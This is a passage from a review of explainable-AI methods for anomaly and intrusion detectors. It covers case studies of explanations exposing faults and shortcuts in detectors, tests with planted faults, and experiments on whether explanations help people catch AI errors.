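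The improvement is plausible, but Jutte and Odyurt did not test it on strictly new data. Although the test windows came from six recordings that were not used to train the network, they examined the errors on these recordings before lengthening the window, then measured the gain on the same recordings.

It is also unclear how much SHAP contributed. Designers of such networks routinely try several window lengths, and doing so would have led to the same choice. Jutte and Odyurt leave a comparison with automatic tuning to future work. SHAP did give them a reason for the change, which an automatic search would not, and it led them to the histogram, although that is an ordinary plot of the data.

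### Earlier repairs and diagnoses

*DeepAID* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives one of the clearest older examples of a repair. The example concerns Kitsune, a network intrusion detector that computes over 100 statistics for each packet and passes them to a group of autoencoders. Some false alarms had enormous reconstruction errors. DeepAID's explanation of a typical one listed five features, all covariances or correlation coefficients, with values of around 10²⁸. A correlation coefficient can't exceed 1, so the fault had to be in the calculation.

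Kitsune's software used an approximation for these statistics. Han and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation, and false alarms on traffic from the Mirai botnet fell from 1,556 to 79, while correct alarms fell only from 66,597 to 66,476. Measuring the gain on the same traffic is less of a concern here than in the window-length study, because correcting a formula does not fit the detector to particular errors. But a routine check that each feature stayed within its possible range would have found the fault without explaining the model.

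They also tried to reduce false alarms without repairing the model. An analyst looks at the explanation of an alarm and gives a verdict, and a second, simpler model stores the important features with that verdict. In one test, after they marked ten false alarms as normal, the false alarm rate fell from 8.2% to zero and the share of attacks detected rose from 97.6% to 100%. The second model had also received 200 labelled examples of each of five attack types, so the ten corrections were not the only new information. If a pattern is stored as normal, a later attack with the same pattern may go unnoticed.

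Another experiment used the stored explanations to choose which false alarms to retrain on. Retraining on 30% of the examples, chosen this way, removed more false alarms than retraining on 60% chosen at random. This at least compares the explanations with an alternative, although random choice is a weak one.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) examines a supercomputer run that had a network problem but that an autoencoder classified as healthy. The method looks for a similar run in the training data that the model assigns to the other class, then copies as few of its measurements as possible into the misclassified run until the model's output changes. Using real recordings avoids impossible readings within any one measurement, though a mixture of two runs may still be unrealistic.

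In this case, the method had to replace six network measurements together. Ates and colleagues concluded that the autoencoder would have detected the problem only if it had caused more traffic. They did not then change the model or run a new test. An engineer would still have to decide whether the threshold was too high or the problem was too mild to matter.

Their most useful result for error analysis may be that the substitutions that explain one error can also correct similar ones. They took the substitutions from explanations of misclassified runs and applied them to other runs with the same correct and predicted classes. On average, one explanation corrected over 40% of these errors. An engineer could therefore learn about a group of errors from a few explanations, but could not assume that one explanation covered the whole group.

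### Shortcuts in network security

A detector can score well in testing by relying on an accident of data collection. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) searches for such shortcuts with Trustee, which trains a small decision tree to reproduce a model's answers. The tree describes the model as a whole, whereas SHAP and LIME explain one answer at a time.

One model distinguished virtual private network (VPN) traffic from other traffic almost perfectly, using the first 784 bytes of each session. A decision tree that used only three bytes matched all its classifications on the test cases. The three bytes contained nothing specific to VPNs. All the non-VPN recordings included an extra header that about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked, so the same byte position held different information in the two classes.

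Jacobs and colleagues then altered the VPN recordings to see whether the model depended on these bytes.

| Bytes altered | Model's F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| The three in the tree | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

Altering the three bytes had no effect. The general diagnosis was right, since the model's performance collapsed when the researchers scrambled the headers, but the tree was wrong about which bytes mattered. Many bytes carried the same clue and the model could use others, so deleting those three would not have fixed it. A surrogate can therefore match all of a model's answers on the available data without describing how the model reaches them.

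In another case, a random forest had perfect scores at detecting Heartbleed attacks, which trick a server into returning data from its memory. The tree identified these attacks by the size of the server's largest reply. Looking further, Jacobs and colleagues noticed that the attackers in the training data had never closed their connections, which gave those attacks unusually long gaps between packets. For a more direct test, they generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks that closed the connection after each theft, and the classifier caught none of them.

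For a third model, an intrusion detector with an F1 score of 0.999, the tree relied on the time-to-live (TTL) field, a counter that drops by one at each router. The attacks in the training data had come from outside the network and the normal traffic from inside, so TTL values separated the two. When the researchers removed this field and other prominent ones and retrained the model, it used other shortcuts and still scored 0.990. On traffic from a university campus, its average F1 score was 0.282. The model therefore did not generalise, but the TTL field may not be the reason, because a campus network differs from the training network in many ways.

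These experiments exposed faults without repairing them, but the follow-up, *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023), went on to repair a detector of password-guessing attacks. The researchers trained four kinds of model on traffic from a campus network and tested them on a network spread over several cloud providers. The decision trees showed that all four relied on the TTL field. SHAP and LIME also ranked it first in all 100 examples the researchers checked. Nearly all the computers that generated normal traffic had the same TTL value because of the way the campus network was built.

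The researchers collected new data from a wider mix of computers. The trees then revealed another shortcut, the initial window size in the server's reply, which should be only weakly related to an attack. For the third dataset, they changed the attack program to open a new connection for each guess and added more varied normal traffic. The table gives the range of F1 scores for the four models on the cloud network.

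| Training data | First dataset | Second dataset | Third dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 0.56–0.66 | 0.61–0.78 | 0.92–0.95 |
| With more data of the same kind | 0.51–0.57 | 0.67–0.82 | not tested |
| Without the suspect feature | 0.55–0.87 | 0.58–0.91 | not tested |

This is the strongest evidence for explanations among these cases, because the researchers tested on a different network from the one used for training and compared their approach with others. Just collecting more data helped much less. Dropping the suspect feature nearly matched the final result for two models but left the other two at 0.58 and 0.63.

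The comparison lacks an important condition in which an expert collects more varied data without seeing any explanation. The last repair also changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that the window size was the main problem.

After that repair, neither the trees nor SHAP and LIME showed any obvious shortcut. Yet the average F1 score dropped to about 0.84 when the researchers switched to another password-guessing program, a weakness the explanations had not revealed. Training on attacks from both programs raised the score to 0.93. Similarly, Jacobs and colleagues listed Kitsune among the models vulnerable to data unlike their training data, a year after Han and colleagues had corrected its statistics.

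### Tests with planted faults

In a case study, nobody knows how many faults the explanations failed to reveal. Researchers can find out by planting faults themselves, as Adebayo and colleagues did in 2020 with image classifiers and about 15 attribution methods.

To test whether attributions can reveal a shortcut, researchers trained a model on pictures in which every bird appeared against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The trained model classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the wrong cue. The researchers then compared each method's attributions with the pattern expected from a model that relied on the background, using an index of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The methods scored 0.78 to 0.98, but the expected pattern was itself partly based on the attributions for a background alone, which favours the methods.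 Against a simpler pattern that gave all the weight to the background, most scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two scored below 0.1. Most methods therefore revealed the model's reliance on the background, though less cleanly than the higher scores suggest.

Wrong labels were much harder to find. In the flipped-label experiment described earlier, attributions for mislabelled pictures had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 with those from the correctly trained model.

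Explanations did help find wrong labels in *X-WAD*, but the task was different. Adebayo and colleagues looked at attributions for mislabelled training examples. In *X-WAD*, Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin used explanations of correctly labelled attacks that the model had missed to see what it had learned to accept, and then searched the training data. If the 13.8% figure is right, nearly a quarter of the requests labelled normal were attacks. Many of these shared the same strings, which gave the researchers a pattern to search for that randomly flipped labels would not have.

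The 2020 tests also included inputs of the wrong kind, such as pictures of clothing given to a model trained on handwritten digits. The attributions often looked much like those from a model trained on clothing, but for most methods the two models' pixel rankings were almost unrelated. So part of the problem was that people judge attribution pictures by eye. That part might be smaller for a plant detector, whose attributions come as a list of named sensors.

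In all these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when the user does not. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added one of three signals (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of a single class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to other pictures switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if each signal did so less than 10% of the time.

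Attributions worked fairly well when the user knew about the tag and looked at pictures that contained it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to the correct explanation was 0.65 to 0.81. But attributions for sound models, which ignored the tag, had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to that same explanation, so a user checking for the tag could easily have judged a sound model faulty. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the user knew about it.

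The researchers simulated a user who did not know about the signal by comparing the attributions of faulty and sound models on pictures without it. For the tag in hand X-rays, three of the four methods gave similarities of 0.35 to 0.39, and guided backpropagation gave 0.75. By the paper's rule of thumb, the lower figures mean that the attributions looked rather different. An engineer usually has only one trained detector, so she could not make this comparison. Even if she noticed a difference, an attribution for a picture without the tag could not highlight the tag.

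*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. The disagreement is partly about whether an explanation need only contain some trace of the fault, or a person must also be able to recognise it.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested this with 200 people, some of whom knew about the possible signals. The participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for use. The table gives the median ratings for faulty models, so lower is better.

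| Explanation shown | Signal unknown | Signal known |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad attributions | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV, which tests for a concept that the user names | 3 | 2 |

All the explanations made people somewhat more doubtful, but a rating of 3 is not a rejection. The only people who clearly rejected the faulty models were those who knew about the signals and saw TCAV explanations. In the smaller 2020 study of 54 people, a model that relied on backgrounds received median ratings of 2 or 3. Participants firmly rejected models with other faults, but mainly because they could see that the models' answers were wrong.

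Tests that use planted faults have their own weakness, since a stripe added to an X-ray is not much like a drifting sensor. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that results from such tests might not transfer to real problems, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series.

### Why the cases look better than the tests

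An engineer who already suspects a fault in a detector needs only the right comparison to confirm it. If she suspects that a water plant's detector relies on a maintenance valve, she can check the detector's scores for windows in which the valve moved. But if she has never thought of the valve, she may not examine any of those windows, and even if she did, a high score might not seem odd to her.

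Explanations can still reveal unsuspected faults when the fault is frequent and easy to recognise. The TTL shortcut affected every answer, so any sample of explanations would have shown it, and a network expert could tell from the feature's name that it was irrelevant. The hospital tag was harder to find because it appeared only in some pictures, and the blur was harder to recognise because it had no clear outline. If a plant detector misbehaves only during a rare cleaning cycle, a sample of explanations could miss the fault, as it could with the hospital tag.

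Successes are also more likely to be published, because most of these cases come from papers that introduce or promote an explanation method, and a failed attempt to debug a detector makes a poor demonstration. None of the papers reports how many explanations led researchers to suspect something harmless. Jacobs and colleagues list seven models and suspect a fault in all of them, although they call three of the faults only likely or potential. Without some sound models in the list, we can't tell how often the method would raise a false suspicion. The 2022 tests did include sound models, and the attributions often pointed to a fault that was not there.

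### Plainer tools for the same job

Several of these faults could be found without explaining the model. Kitsune's impossible correlations would have appeared in a table of each feature's smallest and largest values. The overlapping current levels appeared in a histogram, and in the traffic-signal study a plot of the raw traffic would probably have revealed the recovery period. An engineer could have found the TTL shortcut by trying to separate attacks from normal traffic with one feature at a time, since a single cut-off on that field achieved most of the separation. Such checks take little time, so it makes sense to run them first. They are less likely to find a fault that lies in a combination of readings, each of which looks ordinary.

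Grouping errors by operating condition answers a question that attributions usually don't, namely when the detector goes wrong. Here are invented figures for a water tank:

| Condition | Normal readings | False alarms | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank filling fast | 500 | 70 | 14% |
| All other times | 9,500 | 30 | 0.3% |

An attribution might rank the level sensor first for all 100 false alarms, but the grouping shows that fast filling is the main problem. The engineer can then check whether the training data contain enough fast filling or whether splashing disturbs the sensor's readings. In *X-WAD*, grouping the remaining errors by attack type helped in the same way. Results for nearly every type improved greatly after relabelling, but the detector still missed a noticeable share of protocol manipulation attacks. Bitussi and Doriguzzi-Corin suspect that their search did not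 find all the patterns of this attack.

Grouping works only if the plant records the relevant condition and somebody thinks to use it, so it does not solve the problem of unsuspected faults either. But it combines well with explanations. An engineer could explain a few errors from each group, and the result from Ates and colleagues suggests that those explanations would often apply to other errors in the same group.

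The most direct alternative for finding bad labels is to trace a prediction back to the training examples that shaped it. Influence functions estimate how a model's output would change if one example had carried less weight in training. Self-influence, a related measure, estimates how much a training example affects the model's prediction for that example. Mislabeled examples tend to have high self-influence because little else in the data supports their labels.

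In a small trial, Adebayo and colleagues sorted a training set by self-influence and had to check an average of 11% of it to reach each of 50 mislabelled pictures. A random order would require about 50%, and a perfect order about 5%, since 10% of the labels were wrong. Self-influence did much better than attributions did on the same kind of fault, but the researchers caution that the method needs far more testing.

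Self-influence would probably work less well on the labels in *X-WAD*. When thousands of similar attacks are all labelled "normal", removing one changes little because the rest still train the detector to classify such attacks as normal. It would be better to start from a missed attack and list the training examples that contributed most to its being classified as normal. A text search did much the same thing in *X-WAD*, but sensor readings rarely repeat exactly, so a plant engineer would need a measure of similarity or influence instead.

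Tracing also depends on which example the user starts with. In the 2022 tests, more of the training examples ranked as most influential contained the planted signal when the model was faulty, but the user had to start with a picture that contained the signal.

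## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge a detector

The researchers who found those faults had time to study their models closely. An operator may have only a few minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, and may know little about the model that raised it. Experimenters test whether an explanation helps by comparing people who see one with people who make the same decisions without it. The most relevant experiments so far involve spacecraft faults, circuit boards, medical tests and simulated control rooms. No participants judged a plant's detector from a ranking of its sensors, so the results may only partly apply to that task.

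### Trust, agreement and accuracy

The experiments measure several outcomes, and an explanation can improve one while making another worse. Stated trust is what people report in a questionnaire. Agreement is how often a person's final decision matches the system's answer, and accuracy is how often that decision is right. Error detection can mean overruling individual wrong answers or noticing that the system has become unreliable. Experimenters also record the time people take, their perceived workload, and their situation awareness, which is how well they know what the process is doing and where it is heading.

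Suppose an explanation makes an engineer trust a detector more, so that she follows more of its verdicts, both right and wrong. The invented figures below illustrate this for two detectors, one wrong in 10% of cases and the other in 50%.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts that she follows | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong verdicts that she overrules | 60% | 30% |
| Agreement, detector errs in 10% of cases | 76% | 88% |
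| Accuracy, detector errs in 10% of cases | 78% | 84% |
| Agreement, detector errs in 50% of cases | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy, detector errs in 50% of cases | 70% | 60% |

Agreement rises with both detectors, but accuracy rises only with the reliable one. If e is the detector's error rate, F the share of right verdicts that she follows and R the share of wrong verdicts that she overrules, then

accuracy = (1 − e) · F + e · R

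Here the explanation raises F by 10 points and lowers R by 30, so it helps only when e is below 10/(10 + 30), or 25%. Appropriate reliance means F and R are both high, which neither a trust questionnaire nor the rate of agreement can show.

For an operator who reviews only alarms, e is the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher than the detector's overall error rate.

### Diagnosing anomalies with an assistant

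In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to diagnose anomalies with the help of an AI agent. Three groups of participants worked with agents of high, medium or low accuracy. Each participant had one session with explanations of the agent's recommendations and one without. The researchers counted correct diagnoses, timed them, and used questionnaires to measure trust, workload, situation awareness and confidence.

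People performed better and reported higher trust, situation awareness and confidence in the sessions with explanations. The agent's accuracy significantly affected their performance, perceived workload and confidence, but not their trust in it.

Explanations raised trust, while a less accurate agent did not clearly lower it, so trust may have been a poor guide to how good the advice was. But with only about ten people at each level of accuracy, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

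The better performance may have come about because the explanations persuaded people to accept more of the correct recommendations, helped them reject wrong ones, or taught them something about the anomaly. Comparing cases where the agent was right with cases where it was wrong would separate the first two causes. A session with the same background information but no recommendation would test the third.

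In the group's next experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Dutta, Josan and colleagues varied how much explanation people received while diagnosing simulated spacecraft anomalies with an agent called Daphne. The basic explanations described in words how likely each diagnosis was. The advanced ones gave numerical likelihoods and a detailed justification. Half of the scenarios in each session had a clear diagnosis, and the other half were uncertain.

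People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, and the advanced explanations helped most in those scenarios. This makes sense, because someone who sees that two diagnoses are almost equally likely has a reason to look for more evidence. But the advanced version added both numbers and justifications, so either could have caused the gain. If the numbers caused most of it, a detector might help its operators more by showing how far an alarm is above the threshold than by listing sensors.

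Earlier tests of the same assistant compared having the whole assistant with having none, so they cannot show whether its explanations helped or whether people would have noticed bad advice. *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT* (Josan, 2022) reports that average workload was 45.5 with the assistant and 66.0 without it, and that over 70% of participants considered it reliable and trustworthy. Josan, Dutta and Abbott compared 12 people's work on five anomalies with the assistant and five without.

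### Heat maps on circuit boards and X-rays

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations on people doing something close to their normal work. At a Siemens factory, 48 workers each inspected pictures of 200 circuit boards, 28 of which were defective. Everyone saw a picture of a faultless board for comparison and an AI's quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. One randomly chosen group also saw a heat map that marked where the board seemed to differ from a faultless one. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed lesions. All the radiologists saw a similar score, and one group also saw a heat map.

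Heat maps raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on defective and faultless items, from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. The median error rate in the factory fell to about a fifth. People took about five seconds per board and ten per X-ray, no longer than without the heat maps.

The published rates can be converted into the average number of mistakes per person.

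| | Missed defects or lesions | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 boards, AI alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 200 boards, workers with score | 5.0 | 8.3 | 13.3 |
| 200 boards, workers with score and heat map | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| 50 X-rays, AI alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 50 X-rays, radiologists with score | 0.7 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| 50 X-rays, radiologists with score and heat map | 0.7 | 9.8 | 10.5 |

Workers who saw only the score made more mistakes than the AI would have made alone, mainly because they overruled it when it was right. Workers who also saw heat maps followed 98.6% of its correct predictions, compared with 93.5% without them, which prevented about ten mistakes per worker over 195 boards. They also overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4%, but the AI was wrong on only five boards, so this prevented only about half a mistake per worker. Nearly all of the benefit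 in the factory therefore came from workers following correct predictions more often.

The radiologists also followed more of the AI's correct predictions when they had heat maps (82.1% instead of 72.4%), but they overruled fewer of the wrong ones (50.8% instead of 57.7%). The overruling rates again rest on five AI errors per person. If the two groups were about equal in size and the decisions were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. This is weak evidence that the heat maps did harm, and it doesn't show that they helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Accuracy was higher with heat maps because the radiologists called fewer healthy lungs diseased. They missed as many lesions as the radiologists without heat maps.

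Senoner and colleagues expected heat maps to help people follow correct predictions and overrule wrong ones. The factory results support both expectations, but the radiology results support only the first. An engineer looking for a detector's faults mostly needs help overruling wrong predictions.

### Experiments with deliberate errors

Five errors per person are too few to learn much about how people handle a system's mistakes, so some experimenters deliberately make the system give wrong answers.

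Prinster and Mahmood (2024), in *AI Explanation Type Affects Physician Diagnostic Performance and Trust in AI*, gave 220 physicians correct and incorrect AI advice about chest X-rays. They compared local explanations, which concern the image at hand, with global ones, which concern how the AI reaches its decisions in general. DOTmed, a medical equipment news site, reports the average accuracy of the physicians' diagnoses:

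| | Local explanation | Global explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |

When the advice was incorrect, physicians got about three quarters of the diagnoses wrong with either type of explanation. These averages don't show how much of that was due to the advice and how much to difficult images, but we would expect better results if the explanations were good at exposing bad advice. According to Yi, one of the senior authors, physicians who saw local explanations, the kind SHAP and LIME produce for an alarm, tended to trust the AI's diagnosis more quickly, whether or not it was right.

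Explanations in prose may be even more persuasive. DHInsights describes an experiment in which some participants saw only an AI's answer and others also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the answer was wrong, accuracy dropped by 14.6% with the answer alone and by 21.1% with the explanation. The explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, and often made people more confident in a wrong answer, even though the experimenters had deliberately made some explanations poor. This is a reason to be cautious about systems that turn attribution scores into prose.

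A detector can also raise a correct alarm with a wrong explanation, such as an attribution that ranks a healthy sensor first. The benchmarks suggest that this happens often. *Don't be Fooled* (2024) tested the effect of such mismatches on 160 people. Incorrect explanations of correct advice lowered the joint performance of person and AI. They also led participants to pick up faulty ways of reasoning and left them knowing less about how to do the task after the AI's help had ended.

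That harm would not show up in a count of correctly handled alarms. Suppose a ranking keeps putting the level sensor first when the fault is in a pump. The crew eventually finds the pump, and the plant records each alarm as correctly handled. But the operator may be learning that this pattern of readings means a bad level sensor, and she will then misdiagnose the fault when the detector is out of service.

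Errors may be hardest to catch when the system making them used to be reliable. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, including final-year students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

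The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Each recording had only two possible answers, and the AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so the physicians still followed it 42% of the time. Half of the physicians had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and those first answers did not become significantly less accurate. These physicians could still do the task, but many of them switched to the wrong answer after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their first answers began to fall earlier than their trust in the AI did.

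Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Requiring physicians to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, which was meant to keep them thinking for themselves, didn't help. On the last ten recordings, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer at the start. Schlicker and colleagues had also mismatched the sound and picture in these recordings as an extra sign of malfunction, so part of the result may come from the confusing recordings rather than the AI's answers.

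They suggest that explanations or signs of uncertainty might help people notice a failing system, but they did not test this. A plant detector that degrades as equipment ages poses the same problem over months instead of 40 recordings, and its operators would probably find the change harder to see. Comparing alarms with maintenance findings every week seems safer than relying on someone to notice.

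### Telling people where the system fails

Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*, told some participants beforehand about a specific weakness of the AI and where it could make errors, rather than explaining each answer. Other participants used the same AI without this information. In both experiments, the informed participants did better, particularly in situations where the AI erred. Their trust after using the system was no lower.

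This is almost the opposite of what happened with the radiologists. The informed participants knew when to be suspicious, so they didn't need to become more suspicious in general. In the earlier formula, the information raised R, apparently without lowering F much.

An engineer could write such a warning for a plant from a table of false alarms grouped by operating condition: "This detector often raises false alarms while the tank is filling fast." An operator can check whether the tank is filling fast without knowing anything about Shapley values. But somebody has to know the weakness already, and the experiment gives no reason to expect help with weaknesses that nobody has found. An outdated warning could also lead an operator to dismiss a real alarm.

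### Speed and awareness in the control room

Two experiments on other decision aids, in settings more like a plant, show that an aid can speed people up without improving their understanding.

In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues simulated a refinery unit that separates light from heavy hydrocarbons. Their 61 participants, all chemical engineering students, watched 23 measured variables and chose the cause of each disturbance from a list. A correct answer earned one point, and a wrong answer from the right part of the unit earned half a point. In half of the tasks, the display also predicted alarms an average of 28 seconds before they went off.

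With these early warnings, the students reached a diagnosis in 124 seconds instead of 144. Their average score was 0.65 instead of 0.70, a difference that was not statistically significant. The warnings did direct attention to variables relevant to the fault, which rose from 78% to 89% of clicks among the students with the lowest overall scores. Yet those students' average score fell from 0.46 to 0.29.

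The best students scored 0.94 with or without warnings, but Adhitya and colleagues had defined this group by its high total score, which left little room for a difference. The weaker students did worse with warnings. A larger share of their clicks went to relevant variables, but they clicked less overall, 3.8 times on average instead of 5.75, so they made fewer relevant clicks too. They may have settled on an answer before gathering enough evidence. A feature ranking also tells people where to look, so it could have the same effect on an operator who doesn't know how the process works. Over 77% of the students found the warnings helpful, another sign that people's opinion of an aid is a poor measure of its effect.

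Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, simulated a formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. Of their 48 participants, mostly students, 23 followed on-screen procedures for each alarm. The other 25 had a support system that named the likely fault and recommended actions, such as switching a valve to manual control and setting the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour.

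The average reaction time fell from 276 to 107 seconds in one scenario and from 267 to 63 in another. The difference was not significant in the third and most complicated scenario. These times measure how soon people took an action that the system had recommended. The system's advice was eventually right in all three scenarios, so the experiment could not show what people would do with bad advice.

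The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. In a questionnaire after each scenario, the two groups rated their awareness about equally. But when the researchers interrupted the scenarios to ask questions about the plant, the group with the support system scored significantly lower. These participants may have lost track of the plant without realising it. That would matter most when the system fails, because the operator would have to take over with a poorer idea of what was going on.

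Overall workload scores did not differ significantly between the groups, although the paper's abstract says the support system reduced cognitive workload. The clear difference was that people with the system felt less frustrated.

### Why the results differ

The main reason seems to be how easily a person can check the explanation. When a heat map marks a spot on a picture of a circuit board, a factory worker can compare that spot with the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. If nothing is missing, the worker has learned that the AI is wrong. On an X-ray, the mark may lie over a faint shadow that could be a lesion or a rib. The radiologist still has to make the same difficult judgement as before, so the heat map mostly shows that the AI has a reason.

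A bar chart of 51 sensors is harder to check than either. If the chart puts the conductivity analyser AIT504 first, the operator has to open that sensor's history, remember what is usual for the plant's present state, and compare the reading with the flows and pressures around it. Even then, the readings may not reveal which instrument is wrong, as in the two-gauge example. Designers could make the check easier by showing the reading next to the detector's prediction and the same sensor's record from a similar normal period. This would give the operator a normal example for comparison, like the faultless board in the factory. The idea seems promising, but it needs its own experiment.

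An explanation that a person can check at a glance may still do harm if it points to the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) raises the concern, based on earlier research on visual cues, that an inspector who looks straight at the highlighted spot may search the rest of the picture less carefully. Similarly, a plant operator might check the three highest-ranked sensors, find nothing wrong and dismiss the alarm, when the faulty pump's sensor was ranked twelfth.

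The system's error rate matters just as much. The circuit-board AI was wrong on only 2.5% of the pictures, so almost anything that made workers follow it more was bound to help. The heat maps raised radiologists' accuracy by 9.7 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.9 points when the AI was wrong, so heat maps with the same effects would have lowered overall accuracy only if the AI had been wrong more than 58% of the time. Few designers would deploy such an inaccurate AI for X-rays, but most of the alarms from a detector of rare events can easily be false. Suppose 1% of readings are anomalous and the detector catches 90% of them while flagging 2% of normal readings. Out of 10,000 readings, it flags 90 correctly and 198 wrongly, so 69% of its alarms are false. An explanation that made operators trust those alarms more could do harm, even though the detector's overall accuracy is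 98%.

The evidence on expertise is mixed. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with people recruited online, heat maps improved balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid helped novices detect threats but made no significant difference to certified screeners, who were already much better. These results suggest that inexperienced people can benefit a good deal when the thing to be found is visible. The refinery experiment suggests the opposite for tasks where people have to work out a cause from many readings, because the weaker students did worse. Experts may have an advantage because they know what else should be true if the explanation is right. For instance, if the inlet valve is stuck open, the level downstream should also be rising.

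More explanation does not necessarily help experts either. *The impact of AI explanations on clinicians' trust* reports that increasing the level of explanation did not always improve trust or diagnosis in an experiment with 28 clinicians involved in diagnosing breast cancer. The format of an explanation may affect how people feel more than how well they decide. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* compared a decision tree, highlighted text, a table and a flowchart as ways of presenting an AI's medical reasoning. The format significantly changed people's trust and mental effort, with the decision tree taking the least effort, but not the accuracy of their diagnoses. A designer who chose a display by asking users which they trusted would therefore have learned little about how well it helped them diagnose.

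Time pressure probably matters too, but the evidence is weaker because these experiments seldom varied it separately. The factory workers had about ten seconds per board and used five, which was enough to glance at a mark. Nobody could check a ranking of sensors against the plant's history in that time. An operator in a hurry would have to accept the ranking or ignore it, and either way the explanation cannot improve her judgement of the alarm. An engineer who investigates the detector's errors a week later has time to check, so results from fast tasks may underestimate how much explanations help her.

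User studies of explanations differ in so many design features at once that no single comparison can isolate the effect of one. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, and recorded 70 variables for each.

Most of these experiments also leave out subjective decisions. Müller points out in *Can visual decisions be manipulated by explainable artificial intelligence?* that researchers usually study excessive trust in tasks with a right answer, while many real decisions depend on subjective criteria, such as whether a faulty chocolate bar is still good enough to keep. An operator makes a similar judgment when she decides whether a tank recovering from an attack still counts as abnormal, and an explanation could shift her standard without making her decision contradict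 any label.

An experiment on plant detectors would have to vary independently whether the alarm is real and whether the attribution is right. A good operator would respond differently to each of the four combinations.

| | Attribution names the responsible input | Attribution names an unrelated input |
|---|---|---|
| Real anomaly | Accept the alarm and inspect that component | Accept the alarm but look elsewhere |
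| False alarm | Dismiss the alarm and report what misled the detector | Dismiss the alarm and the ranking |

A control group would see only the alarms and the raw readings. Missed detections would need separate trials, in which people examine a period without an alarm. The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. Each group would need to make nearly 400 decisions about wrong verdicts for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share that people overrule. If each person saw five wrong verdicts, as in the factory and radiology experiments, that would take almost 80 people per group, and more if some people are consistently better at spotting errors. Showing each person 20 wrong verdicts would reduce the number of people needed, but participants might learn to distrust a detector that fails so often.

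## Interviews, surveys and trials with plant staff

Practitioners know how they handle an alarm and what slows them down, but they may not know whether an explanation would improve their decisions. Most of the students in the refinery simulation found the early warnings helpful, but their diagnoses were no better with them. Surveys and interviews are therefore better evidence of what staff need than of what improves their decisions.

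### Seven practitioners rate a list of suspects

For their NDSS paper, Fung and colleagues asked seven practitioners how useful an imperfect attribution would be. Five had security roles, one was a consultant and researcher, and one supervised people who control unmanned vehicles. Four of the seven had used machine-learning detectors.

Each participant saw a sample output for one SWaT attack, which listed sensors and actuators with their readings and attribution scores, sorted from highest score to lowest. The researchers varied the length of the list and the share of attacks in which it would omit the manipulated component. Participants rated each version from 1 ("not at all useful") to 5 ("extremely useful"). The table gives the average ratings, with the omission rates in brackets.

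| Features shown | High omission rate | Medium omission rate | Low omission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.29 (70%) | 2.00 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) |
| 5 | 1.57 (50%) | 2.57 (30%) | 4.14 (10%) |
| 10 | 1.57 (40%) | 2.86 (20%) | 4.29 (5%) |
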